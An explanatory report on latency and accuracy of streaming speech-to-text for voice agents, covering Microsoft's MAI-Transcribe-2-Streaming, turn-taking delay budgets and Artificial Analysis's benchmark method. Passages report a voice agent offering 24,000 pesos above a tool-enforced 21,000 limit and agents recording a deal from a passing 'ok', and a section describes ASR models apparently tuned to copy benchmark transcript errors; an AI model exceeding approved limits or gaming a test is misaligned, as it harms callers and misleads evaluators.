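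According to reports of the launch, the model produces a first guess quickly and revises it as more audio arrives. An encoder with a short look-ahead, a transducer with beam search or a system with a second pass could all behave this way, so the description isn't enough to identify the design.

Two Chinese news reports differ slightly on how soon Microsoft says the first words appear after the model receives audio. 李 gives a little over 100 milliseconds, while 新浪网's *微软推出流式转录模型 MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026) gives within 100 milliseconds. 李's figure fits better with the latency of about 128 milliseconds listed on Microsoft AI's product page. The page labels this latency "model inference", which suggests that it excludes the time audio and text spend travelling over the internet. The page doesn't specify when the measurement starts.

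The claimed 100 milliseconds is probably the delay in processing a piece of audio that already contains enough sound for a guess. It can't be the time between someone starting to speak and a correct word appearing, because the bakery's caller takes about a third of a second to say each word and would still be partway through the first.

Microsoft's latency measurement also doesn't require the guess to be right. For Qwen-Audio-3.0, the Qwen team used a stricter definition, the time until the first correctly recognized token appears on the screen. That model took less than 200 milliseconds at its fastest setting. Microsoft's lower number therefore doesn't show that its model is faster.

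Microsoft also claims that text appeared about twice as fast as the closest competitor's in its internal tests. This is harder to interpret because 李's report doesn't name the competitor or explain how Microsoft measured speed. If both claims use the same measure, the competitor took a little over 200 milliseconds, and the difference is about a tenth of a second, which few people reading captions would notice. The comparison would also favour a model that displays guesses early and often revises them, so a stability figure for each model would make it more informative.

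## What early text does for a voice agent

A voice agent can use text that arrives mid-sentence to start work before the caller stops talking. Microsoft promotes MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming partly for this purpose. According to 李, the company says an agent could recognize what a customer needs partway through a sentence, then start reasoning or preparing a tool call (a request to other software, such as a booking system). How much time this saves depends on how long each step of an ordinary turn takes.

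### The delay in one turn

Suppose a guest phones a hotel and says, "I have a booking under Lindqvist for Friday. Could we check in before noon?" Saying this takes about 4.5 seconds, and the agent has to fetch the booking before it can answer.

Most of the timings below come from *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), which compared three agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played recorded lines to each agent over 77 calls and measured how long the caller would wait to hear a reply. Two agents were chains of separate models, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit Agents. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. The test used one recorded speaker and no real telephone line.

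The text-to-speech figure is the upper end of the range in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which sets out a delay budget for voice agents.

| Step after the guest stops talking | Added delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the turn is over | 580 ms | LiveKit's usual wait, Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Final transcript | 130 ms | Artificial Analysis's figure for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, reported by 李 |
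| Fetching the booking | 1,000 ms | typical cost of a tool call, Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| First words from the language model | 680 ms | LiveKit's agent, Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| First sound from text-to-speech | 200 ms | *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* |
| Audio travelling to and from the agent | 190 ms | Pipecat's agent, Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| **Total** | **2,780 ms** | |

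The guest would wait nearly 2.8 seconds in total. That total is realistic, because Pipecat's agent had a median delay of 2.8 seconds on turns with a tool call, although most of the delays in it come from the same study. A real phone network would add more delay.

Other published budgets are shorter, mainly because they leave out the tool call. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) estimates 1,600 milliseconds for a chain in which each model finishes before the next starts, and 900 milliseconds if the language model sends its first sentence onward while it writes the second. The hotel budget already assumes that kind of overlap.

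Popoca Moran and colleagues cite a study of ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds. Such short gaps imply that listeners plan their replies while the other person is still talking. An agent may not need to be that fast. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, pauses begin to feel disruptive at about one second. Popoca Moran and colleagues also cite an experiment with virtual agents in which delays beyond four seconds made the experience worse.

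The final transcript accounts for less than 5% of the hotel agent's delay. Even an instant transcript would save the guest only 130 milliseconds.

### Deciding that the turn is over

Pipecat and LiveKit both combine a silence rule with a trained model that estimates whether the speaker has finished. By default, Pipecat's voice activity detector waits for 0.2 seconds of silence, and LiveKit's waits for 0.55. In the freight calls, Pipecat's shorter setting split the caller's lines 513 times, versus 43 for LiveKit. Callers would rarely have noticed, because Pipecat's agent joined the pieces before it answered, and the two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls.

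The trained model can also wait too long. In 31% of responses, LiveKit's detector predicted that the caller had not finished and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds, about 1.9 seconds longer than usual.

*Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) compared four methods on 1,673 silences from real conversations. Each method had a 0.8-second limit, after which the agent treated the turn as finished.

| Method | Finished turns recognized before the limit | Pauses mistaken for the end | Average wait |
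|---|---|---|---|
| Silence timing with Silero VAD | 95.6% | 1 of 37 | 656 ms |
| LiveKit's detector | 91.5% | 1 of 37 | 654 ms |
| Smart Turn, Pipecat's detector | 20.7% | 5 of 37 | 684 ms |
| Braun's own detector | 12.5% | 1 of 37 | 770 ms |

Silence timing did as well as any trained detector. However, the speaker continued after only 37 of the silences, so the test provides little evidence about how often each method would interrupt someone. Braun kept silence timing in the finished agent and used a trained detector only as an additional signal.

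Some speech-to-text models can detect the end of a speaker's turn themselves. In Artificial Analysis's June test of Ink-2, from the speech AI company Cartesia, final text took 0.21 seconds when the model detected the end of the turn from meaning and 0.09 seconds when an outside detector signalled it. The error rates were almost the same. The extra 0.12 seconds would be worthwhile if the model's detection let the agent skip a half-second wait for silence.

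A faster transcript would not have shortened the wait in the freight calls, because the text was ready before the detector registered the end of the speaker's turn in 99.3% of Pipecat's responses and all of LiveKit's. The hotel budget lists the transcript separately because that agent requests final text only after it determines that the guest has finished. It could request the text as soon as the guest goes quiet and receive it during the wait, but if the guest then continued, the model would have finalized some words without using the audio that followed.

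### The same turn with an early start

Early text saves more time when the agent uses it to start the slower steps. If "Lindqvist for Friday" appears 2.5 seconds into the guest's turn, the agent can fetch the booking immediately and have it a second before the guest stops talking.

The agent starts drafting a reply after 160 milliseconds of silence, a delay taken from Braun's agent. By then the provisional text should include "before noon". The agent turns the first words of the draft into audio, but doesn't play the audio until the turn is over and the final text matches the provisional text used for the draft.

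| Milliseconds after the guest stops talking | Agent waits for final text | Agent starts early |
|---|---|---|
| Turn confirmed as over, final text ready | 710 | 710 |
| Booking fetched | 1,710 | 1,000 before the guest stops |
| Language model starts the reply | 1,710 | 160 |
| First words written | 2,390 | 840 |
| First sound ready | 2,590 | 1,040 |
| Guest hears the reply | 2,780 | 1,230 |

Starting early saves 1,550 milliseconds, of which 1,000 come from fetching the booking during the guest's turn and 550 from drafting the reply while the agent waits. The end-of-turn wait no longer adds to the total, because preparing the reply takes longer than the wait. A faster language model would now help more than a faster transcript.

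The agent wastes some of its early work. In Braun's detailed log of 13 turns, the agent used no early reply in four, or 31%. Suppose that in 30% of the hotel's turns a changed word makes both the draft and the fetched booking useless, and that the agent loses no extra time when it starts again. Over 100 turns, the agent would write 130 drafts and make 130 lookups, wasting 30 of each. The average saving would be 0.7 × 1,550, or 1,085 milliseconds. If the fetched booking were still the right one after every such change, the average would rise to 1,385 milliseconds.

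An agent that starts work more often wastes more computation. In *Heartbeat Thinking*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) run a language model on the latest text every half-second, with up to two runs at once. The guest's turn could trigger nine runs, while an agent that waits for the guest to finish would need only one.

### Results from agents that start early

Several groups have measured the savings, though the systems differ too much for a direct ranking.

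Braun's agent had a median delay of 667 milliseconds on the nine turns that used early work and 1,513 milliseconds on the other four, measured from the end of speech to the first audio leaving the server. The gap probably overstates the benefit, since turns with stable text may have been easier in other ways. Braun was also the only person speaking to the agent.

*PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025) describes a system that checks its draft reply each time more of the request arrives and keeps the opening words that still fit. If the whole first sentence survives, its audio is already prepared. The method cut the delay roughly in half on average, but the experiment fed in written text at speaking speed, so the system never had to handle a speech-to-text model revising earlier words.

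Early tool calls matter most when the tool is slow. In *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) tested web searches on a phone. Their software checks the partial transcript for clauses that need a search, first after six words and then after every five more. The median delay fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

Starting the searches early did not reduce the median delay when the agent only stored the results. It was 6.03 seconds, slightly longer than before. The full system gave the results directly to the language model with the final transcript, so the model usually didn't need to request a search. If the model requested the same search anyway, the system reused the stored result.

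The method in *Heartbeat Thinking* began its first correct tool call an average of 4.4 seconds before the speaker stopped, while three conventional chains began theirs 2.5 to 3.5 seconds after. Its answer came after an average of 4.39 seconds, 46% sooner than the fastest conventional chain's. But the agent completed 65% of tasks at the first attempt, which is within the conventional chains' range of 63% to 75%.

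### When the agent acts too soon

Suppose the guest instead says, "Please cancel my booking for Friday, or actually, could you just move it to Saturday?" The first six words form a complete request. An agent that acts on them will cancel a booking the guest wants to keep, and the room may be gone by the time the agent tries to undo the mistake.

Fetching the booking at the same point would do no harm. Jung and colleagues allow early calls only to tools that read information, so a wrong guess can't change an alarm or calendar. They also tested 24 requests that included corrections, withdrawals and changes of subject. The agent made 21 early searches and needed none of the results.

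An agent can understand a correction and still base its answer on old results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 4.0% of recordings led to answers based on wrong or outdated results, even though the details in the tool calls were correct. So the agent has to discard the Friday information as well as look up Saturday.

A pause can cause a similar mistake. If the guest says "Please cancel my booking for Friday" and then stops to check a calendar, an agent that ends turns after a short silence may treat the request as complete. The text could then become final, and the agent could cancel the booking even if it has a rule against acting on provisional text.

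Final text can also contain important errors. One line in the freight calls, spoken in Spanish, was "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The speech-to-text model often dropped "five hundred". Across the two chains, 12 replies showed which amount the agent had understood, and 11 of them used 18,000.

The same study found agents treating a brief acknowledgement as consent. People often say "ok" or "uh-huh" to show they are listening. In one call, the caller wanted 18,000 pesos and said "ok" just as the agent began to make a lower offer. The agent stopped talking and recorded an agreement at 16,500. Its log contained its full planned message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal, so the "ok" looked like an answer to a question the caller had never heard. An "ok" spoken over the agent led to a recorded agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls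 and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls.

Artificial Analysis suggests using the earliest text for simple tasks such as responding to "yes" or "no". The freight calls show that even a correctly transcribed "yes" may not be an answer to the agent's question. The agent also needs a record of what it had said aloud when the caller spoke.

The usual safeguard is to start preparing a response early but wait for the final text before acting on it. Braun's agent keeps draft replies private until the final text arrives, then keeps a draft if only capitals, punctuation or spacing changed and discards it if a word did. It also adds its own speech to the conversation history only after the caller's browser confirms that the audio played, which would prevent the mistake in the 16,500-peso call.

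Actions that are hard to reverse need a further check. Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that the agent repeat an amount and ask for confirmation. They also want the program that records an agreement to check that the caller heard the full amount and accepted it with more than a passing "ok". Simply instructing the language model to check this is less reliable, because the model may misread the conversation. For the hotel, the agent would read back the booking and wait for a clear yes before cancelling it. This adds a turn, but only to calls where a mistake would be serious.

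### Models that take in and produce speech directly

A speech-to-speech model can respond without waiting for a separate transcript, but that doesn't guarantee a faster response. In the freight calls, GPT-Live's median delay was 2.44 seconds, compared with 2.62 for Pipecat and 3.09 for LiveKit. The difference between GPT-Live and Pipecat was too small to establish that either was faster. LiveKit's extra delay came from sending audio to and from a cloud server, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program.

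OpenAI reports a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live. The model's timestamps gave the same delay, but they left out about 1.4 seconds that the audio spent in the network and OpenAI's service. Pipecat's own figure was also too low, by 9%, and LiveKit's was too low by 22%. A developer comparing the two approaches therefore needs to measure the delay at the caller's end.

GPT-Live made its first sound almost half a second before Pipecat, though it was often a filler such as "let me check". Its transcripts had errors in 2.9% of spoken amounts, compared with about 13% for each chain, and an "ok" spoken while it was talking never led to an agreement. Both chains used the same speech-to-text model, Deepgram's nova-3, so a more accurate model might narrow the gap in amounts.

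More reasoning slows direct models too. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, the OpenAI model that Microsoft also sells, takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. According to Microsoft, the model can speak a short preamble before the final answer, which fills some of that time.

Researchers also speed up direct models by starting work early. *Decode Before You Hear* (2026) found that generating a model's output delayed its response by 417 to 1,089 milliseconds. Doing part of that work before the next piece of audio arrived cut the delay to between 74 and 241 milliseconds, with almost no change in the output.

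The main argument for a chain is that it gives developers more control. Li and Grover point out that a developer can add a new language model to a chain as soon as it comes out, whereas changing a direct model requires expensive training on both speech and text. A developer can also adjust how a chain handles interruptions, while GPT-Live has no settings for this.

A chain can also hold back a reply until a tool has approved it. In 65% of the responses that needed a price or compensation check, GPT-Live started talking before the result arrived. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000 limit, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. A chain with a strict check is safer for refunds, though a quick, natural reply may be worth this risk when a caller asks about a hotel's opening hours.

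Some designs combine a speech model with a chain. In *RelayS2S* (2026), a fast speech model begins the reply and the chain produces the rest. The chain's language model has to continue from the words the caller is already hearing, so a poor opening limits what it can say next.

### Voice agents in Microsoft Foundry

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft made voice agents generally available in Foundry Agent Service, its platform for building and running AI agents. Microsoft's *Voice agents in Microsoft Foundry Agent Service now generally available* (2026) describes a service centred on speech-to-speech models. A developer who uses one of these models doesn't need MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming to run the conversation.

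Developers can choose OpenAI's existing GPT Realtime models, GPT Live 1 (the model in the freight calls) or Microsoft Realtime Flash 1. GPT Live 1 listens while it speaks and can pass harder requests to agents that a company has built in Foundry. The hotel could use GPT Live 1 for the conversation and a separate agent, with access to the booking system, to change reservations. This combines the natural conversation of a direct model with some of the control of a chain, but the freight calls suggest that the hotel should still check what GPT Live 1 promises callers while it waits for the other agent.

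Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, still in preview, is a cheaper model for routine work such as customer support and appointments. In Microsoft's internal test on τ³-Voice, a benchmark for voice agents, it scored 70.9 and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1 scored 63.7. It led by 16.6 points in telecom tasks and 3.5 in retail but trailed by 6 in airline tasks, so an airline would have reason to run its own test before switching. The three differences average 4.7 points, less than the overall lead of 7.2, so the overall score must give some areas more weight or include others.

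The agents can connect to company data and outside tools, and guardrails keep their conversations within company policy. They work on websites and with phone and contact-centre systems including Teams Phone, Twilio and Genesys, so a hotel could keep its existing phone system.

Foundry also records a trace of each turn. In Microsoft's example, a customer gets a slow answer to a billing question, and the developer uses the trace to check whether speech recognition, the model, the billing system or speech synthesis caused the delay. The hotel could use the same breakdown to decide whether to start its booking lookup earlier or choose a faster model. It would still need test calls to find out how long guests wait, because a trace recorded inside the service may not include the time audio spends on the phone network.

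## How Artificial Analysis tests streaming transcription

AA-WER Streaming measures how accurately a model transcribes English speech and how long the text takes to arrive after the speaker stops. Artificial Analysis reports the two results together because streaming models have to balance accuracy against speed. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming took first place in this test.

Artificial Analysis's charts mark the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and speed. Suppose model A has a word error rate of 3% and takes 0.15 seconds, model B has 5% and takes 0.05 seconds, and model C has 6% and takes 0.10 seconds. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't because B is both faster and more accurate. A developer would need some other reason to choose C, such as a lower price.

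### The recordings

Artificial Analysis's streaming test uses the same roughly eight hours of audio as its batch test, so developers can compare the accuracy of streaming and batch models.

| Dataset | Content | Samples | Length of each | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk (private) | speech directed at voice agents | 469 | 8–109 seconds | about 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 5–38 seconds | about 119 minutes | 25% |
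| Earnings22 | companies' calls about their financial results | 6 | about 14–22 minutes | about 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes how the firm made AA-AgentTalk. Participants read scripted prompts aloud on their own devices. Reviewers then chose 469 of about 1,300 recordings and checked every transcript. Customer service and other calls to voice agents make up 40% of the prompts, and instructions to AI agents make up another 20%. The speakers belong to 17 accent groups, and about 30% of the recordings have background noise.

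Some scripts include the kinds of mistakes people make when they speak. In one, a customer starts to spell out an account number, says "excuse me" and corrects a letter. But people reading a script probably hesitate and restart less than people on a real call, and the most common microphone was a laptop's built-in one, so error rates on actual phone calls are likely to be higher.

The first version of the batch test, in September 2025, used about six hours of audio, all from public datasets. In February 2026, version 2.0 added AA-AgentTalk and corrected the transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22. It also dropped a third public dataset, the AMI meeting recordings, because fixing the many errors in its transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. In April, version 2.1 changed only how the scoring software treats differences in style. In May, version 2.2 made more such changes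 and introduced the streaming test. Scores from before February aren't comparable with later ones.

### Why half the score comes from private recordings

Artificial Analysis made its own dataset because it found no public test set of people talking to voice agents, and because developers can tune a model to a public test without making it better at transcription in general.

There is good evidence that this happens. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon et al., 2026) tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli passages where the public transcript was wrong. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced the wrong wording 18% to 30% of the time, while those with error rates of 6.5% or more did so at most 10% of the time.

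*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a recording from the VoxPopuli dataset in which a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the public transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the 11 models tested also left it out, though all 11 included it when a generic synthetic voice spoke the same sentence. The six models could therefore transcribe the words, but had apparently learned to copy the public transcripts' patterns when a recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

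One of the six was Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. It isn't part of the MAI-Transcribe family, so this says nothing direct about MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming.

Test sentences that merely appear in training data may do less harm. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found many sentences from two other public speech tests in language models' training text. Training a language model on those sentences only slightly changed the error rate of the speech recognizer built on it.

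A private dataset still has risks. Artificial Analysis has to send the recordings to a provider to test the provider's hosted model, though it doesn't send the checked transcripts. Outsiders also can't inspect those transcripts for mistakes.

When a benchmark gets private recordings from a data supplier, developers can also buy similar data from that supplier. Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard added private recordings from two suppliers in May but left them out of its default average for this reason, according to *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by recruiting its own speakers, but half of its score still comes from public recordings.

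### Why the public transcripts needed correcting

An error in the reference transcript penalizes a model that transcribes the audio correctly. The original 16-word transcript of the "Thank you, Mr President" recording left out "Thank you". A model that included those words had two insertions, for an error rate of 12.5%, while a model that omitted them scored 0%. With the corrected 18-word transcript, the first model scores 0% and the second has two deletions, for an error rate of 11.1%.

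Lebryk and colleagues found likely errors in the transcripts of 40% of the VoxPopuli clips, affecting about 3% of the words. They conclude that a model could get an error rate below 3% on the uncorrected transcripts only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Leading models now have error rates around 2% on the corrected transcripts, so the uncorrected ones could not have ranked them reliably.

The corrections lowered the average model's error rate by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. Artificial Analysis kept repetitions and grammatical mistakes that speakers actually made, but removed partial words, such as "evac-" before "evacuate", because there is no single right way to transcribe them. It has published the corrected transcripts, so others can check them, but developers can also tune their models to them.

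### Which differences count as errors

Artificial Analysis normalizes transcripts before counting errors, which means removing differences in style. It uses a public tool that OpenAI made for its Whisper model, and has added rules for the codes, times and names that are common in requests to voice agents.

| Reference transcript | Model's text | Counted as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| CLM-2024-0873 | CLM 2024 0873 | no |
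| 7:00pm | 7pm | no |
| Mateo | Matteo | no |
| $50 | 50 | yes |
| twelve million twelve million | 24,000,000 | yes |

Accepting both spellings of Mateo is fair because they sound alike, but it is less helpful to a clinic that looks up patients by name. The score also ignores punctuation and most number formatting, so a developer whose software accepts only "19:00" has to test the formatting separately.

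### From errors to a single score

Within each dataset, Artificial Analysis weights each recording's error rate by the recording's length. If a model has an error rate of 20% on a 10-second clip and 2% on a 90-second clip, the average is (10 × 20% + 90 × 2%) ÷ 100, or 3.8%. A simple average would be 11%.

The three dataset scores then combine according to their weights. For an invented model with error rates of 2% on AA-AgentTalk, 3% on VoxPopuli and 6% on Earnings22:

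0.50 × 2% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.25 × 6% = 1.00% + 0.75% + 1.50% = 3.25%

Artificial Analysis gave AA-AgentTalk the largest weight because voice agents are important, but it also wanted to cover formal and technical speech. In this example, though, Earnings22 contributes 1.5 of the 3.25 points, or 46%, because the model makes more errors on it. The invented figures are realistic, since the best results on the three datasets when the streaming test began were 2.8%, 2.0% and 5.3%.

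### How the clock works

The test program sends each recording at the speed of real speech, normally in 20-millisecond slices. If it sent the whole file at once, a model could use the end of a sentence to transcribe the beginning, as a batch model does.

When Silero VAD detects the end of speech, the program requests the final text. Artificial Analysis calls this step forced endpointing. The setup is realistic, since *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) describes Silero as widely used in commercial voice agents.

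Suppose a 12-second clip ends with "deliver it to flat nine B", and the test program is running slightly late:

| Seconds since the program started | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | moment at which speech ends in the recording |
| 12.05 | the program finishes sending that audio and requests the final text; the timer starts |
| 12.11 | the first partial transcript arrives, ending in "flat nine" |
| 12.18 | the final transcript arrives, ending in "flat nine B"; the timer stops |

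The time to the final transcript is 0.13 seconds. Counting from the recording's own timestamp would give 0.18 seconds, because it would include the program's late start in the model's time. The program calculates the word error rate from all the final text for the clip, including any that the model confirmed earlier.

Sometimes a model confirms all its text before the request, so no more final text arrives and the program uses the last final transcript it received. This is common with some services. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation, found that five of the systems it tested confirmed some text during speech in 83% to 99% of messages.

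Anyone repeating the test would also need the detector's settings, which the methodology page doesn't list. For the phonetics program Praat, for example, the University of Amsterdam's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* gives a standard probability threshold of 0.5 and a minimum gap of 0.1 seconds between stretches of speech. Different settings could change when the detector marks the end of speech, and so when the timer starts.

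### Models that don't accept a request for final text

Some models automatically determine when to finalize a transcript. For these, the program waits up to two seconds after the end of speech for a final transcript. If none arrives, it uses the first partial transcript received after the two seconds or, if there isn't one, the latest partial transcript received before then.

| What the model sends after speech ends | Text that counts |
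|---|---|
| a final transcript at 0.6 seconds | the final transcript |
| partial transcripts at 1.4 and 2.3 seconds, no final | the partial from 2.3 seconds |
| a partial transcript at 0.4 seconds, then nothing | the partial from 0.4 seconds |

This lets Artificial Analysis include more models, but the results aren't fully comparable because the latency of these models includes the time they take to decide that the speaker has finished. Models that receive a request don't have to make that decision.

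The test also doesn't measure how well a model decides when a speaker has finished in a real conversation. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) argues that clips cut at the end of speech are misleading for this purpose, because live audio continues after the speaker stops. The paper's test plays continuous recordings and counts how often the system ends a turn during a pause. A developer who wants the model to handle endpointing also needs a test like this.

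### The first partial and the final transcript

Artificial Analysis publishes an error rate and a latency for two moments after speech ends: when the first text arrives and when the final transcript arrives. It calls the first text the "first partial", although it can be a final transcript if the model sends one straight away.

In the delivery example, the first partial arrives after 0.06 seconds and the final transcript arrives 0.07 seconds later. If the clip has 30 words and the only mistake is the missing "B", the error rate is 3.3% for the first partial and 0% for the final transcript.

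Artificial Analysis recommends using the final result to judge accuracy and the first partial when speed matters more, such as when an agent starts a reply it may have to discard. When the test launched, final text was only about 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the first partial on average, and most models' first partials were already as accurate as their final text.

Artificial Analysis advises against comparing the two error rates directly on its methodology page, because the first partial usually reflects an earlier point in the audio. However, its *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes a chart that compares them. The comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether to wait, but a difference between the rates doesn't necessarily mean that a model revised its transcription of words it had already processed.

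### Text that appears while someone is speaking

Both measurements come after the speaker has stopped. AA-WER Streaming does not score the text that appears before then, which a voice agent relies on if it looks up a booking while the speaker is mid-sentence.

Suppose two models return the same final transcript 0.13 seconds after a 10-second request, but one displays each word shortly after the caller says it and the other displays nothing until the end. They would get the same final score. If their first text after the end of speech also matched, the test couldn't distinguish them, even though only the first model would let an agent start work early.

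*Earlybird* (2026) measures each word's emission delay, the time from when the speaker finishes the word to when its transcription stops changing. This penalizes a model that displays a quick guess and corrects it a second later. The delay can be negative if a model predicts a word before the speaker finishes it.

*asr_eval* (2026) measures accuracy during speech by comparing each partial transcript with only the words spoken so far. If a caller has said four words and the model has written three correctly, the transcript has one deletion in four words. Comparing the transcript with the complete sentence would also penalize the model for words the caller hadn't said yet.

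Neither method would be easy to add to AA-WER Streaming. Both require timestamps for each word in the recording, and the *Earlybird* measurements leave out processing time, which matters to callers. The test's first-place result is therefore good evidence about text at the end of a turn, but Microsoft's claims about fast text during speech need other evidence.

### Short clips and six earnings calls

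The test covers only English, and most of its recordings are short. Artificial Analysis usually splits the longer earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds, at pauses where possible, before sending them to streaming models. In June it split all the calls this way, but it now runs some models on whole calls where that better suits the provider's service.

Cutting the audio makes it harder to tell how a model performs in a long conversation, since the model may no longer have a company name from the first minute when it transcribes the tenth. It also weakens the comparison with batch models, which normally receive the complete call.

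The six calls are also a small sample. *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) collected 125 calls, with 119 hours of audio, to represent accents from around the world. The test uses less than 2% of that audio. Each of the six calls accounts for about 4.2% of the overall score, as much as 39 average clips from AA-AgentTalk combined.

A single name can therefore affect the ranking. If a model misspells a chief executive's name 30 times in a 19-minute call, at 150 words a minute, its error rate rises by about one percentage point for that call and 0.04 points overall. When the test launched, the two most accurate models were 0.05 points apart.

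### How much a small lead means

Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for its diarization scores but not for its word error rates. At 150 words a minute, the eight hours of audio contain about 70,000 words. If errors were independent, a measured rate of 2.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 0.1 percentage points.

Errors aren't independent, because a model that has trouble with one speaker's accent will probably make mistakes throughout that person's recordings. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) shows how to allow for this when comparing two models. The ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws clips at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in error rates each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Liu and Peng instead draw whole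 groups of related clips, such as everything one person said in a meeting.

On real meeting recordings, their method made the interval about twice as wide. In a simulation with large groups of closely related clips, the ordinary method's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time. But their method works best with many groups, and Earnings22 has only six calls.

Testing every model on the same recordings makes them easier to compare, because a difficult clip tends to raise all their error rates together. A lead of half a percentage point is probably real for this kind of audio, but one of a few hundredths could easily disappear with different recordings.

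### Network delay

All the latency figures include the time audio and text take to travel between the test program and the provider's servers. Artificial Analysis includes this network delay because customers of a hosted model experience it too, but acknowledges that it is hard to standardize across providers.

This can matter a great deal when the total latency is so short. If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds in the test and 80 milliseconds from a developer's server, a latency of 0.13 seconds becomes 0.20. The methodology page doesn't give the test program's location. *Beyond Word Error Rate* measured the round trip to each provider separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a delay comes from the model or the network.

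In the same study, waits for final text varied by up to 320 milliseconds between repeated tests, more than twice the total latency of MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming. Artificial Analysis averages over hundreds of clips, so its figures should be steadier, but an average can hide occasional long waits. If nine responses take 0.1 seconds each and one takes a full second, the average is 0.19 seconds, but the caller with the slow response would still notice the pause.

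Waits can also get longer when many people use a service at once. *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) tested models with several simultaneous streams and reported confidence intervals for the waits. A call centre expecting hundreds of calls at once would need a similar test on its own connection.

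## The first-place result and the comparison with ElevenLabs and other rivals

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming entered AA-WER Streaming in first place among 38 models. Its final text had a word error rate of 2.5% and arrived 0.13 seconds after speech ended. According to 李, it also ranked first on the earliest text to arrive after speech ended, with the same error rate and a delay of 0.12 seconds.

The previous leader, with an error rate of 2.7%, was Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had been out for only 13 days. Le Fil IA lists three rival streaming models released in the five weeks before Microsoft's: Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live on 26 August, Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe on 1 September and Grok on 18 September. Between June and October, the lowest error rate in the test fell from 3.59% to 2.5%.

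### The October results and the Pareto frontier

Most of the figures below come from reports of Microsoft's launch. Google's result is from August, when 24/7 Wall St. reproduced Artificial Analysis's post about the model, and Deepgram's is from June.

| Model | Company | Word error rate, final text | Time to final text | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Microsoft | 2.5% | 0.13 s | yes |
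| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | xAI | 2.7% | 0.49 s | no |
| Ink Preview | Cartesia | 3.1% | 0.11 s | yes |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | Meta | 3.1% | 0.16 s | no |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | ElevenLabs | 3.6% | 0.14 s | no |
| Ink-2 | Cartesia | 4.0% | 0.07 s | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Google | 4.0% | 0.40 s | no |
| Flux | Deepgram | 7.4% | 0.02 s | yes |

Microsoft's model is on the frontier because it is the most accurate. The other three frontier models are faster. Grok is the second most accurate model in the table, but it is off the frontier because Microsoft's model is both more accurate and faster. The full ranking probably includes at least one more frontier model. In June, Deepgram's Nova-3 returned final text in 0.06 seconds with an error rate of 6.7%, which would put it between Ink-2 and Flux.

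Choosing Flux over Microsoft's model would save 0.11 seconds per turn but roughly triple the errors. The saving would be 4% of the 2.78-second wait in the hotel call, so few voice agents would benefit from choosing Flux.

Grok's extra 0.36 seconds would be easier to notice. Some of that time may come from detecting that the speaker has finished, which Microsoft's 0.13-second figure does not include.

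The first text Microsoft's model returns after speech ends arrives only 0.01 seconds before the final text and is no less accurate overall, so at that point an agent may as well wait for the final text. The test doesn't score text from the middle of a sentence, so it doesn't support Le Fil IA's claim that the accuracy of this early text lets an agent reason or call tools before the user has finished a sentence.

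### ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime

ElevenLabs had one of the strongest models when the streaming test began. These are the main results that Artificial Analysis announced on 1 June, with dashes where the announcement gave no figure:

| Model, June 2026 | Final text | First text after speech ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2, detecting the end of the turn itself | 3.59%, 0.21 s | – |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64%, 0.14 s | 3.65%, 0.13 s |
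| Cartesia Ink-2, with an outside detector | 3.66%, 0.09 s | 4.33%, 0.07 s |
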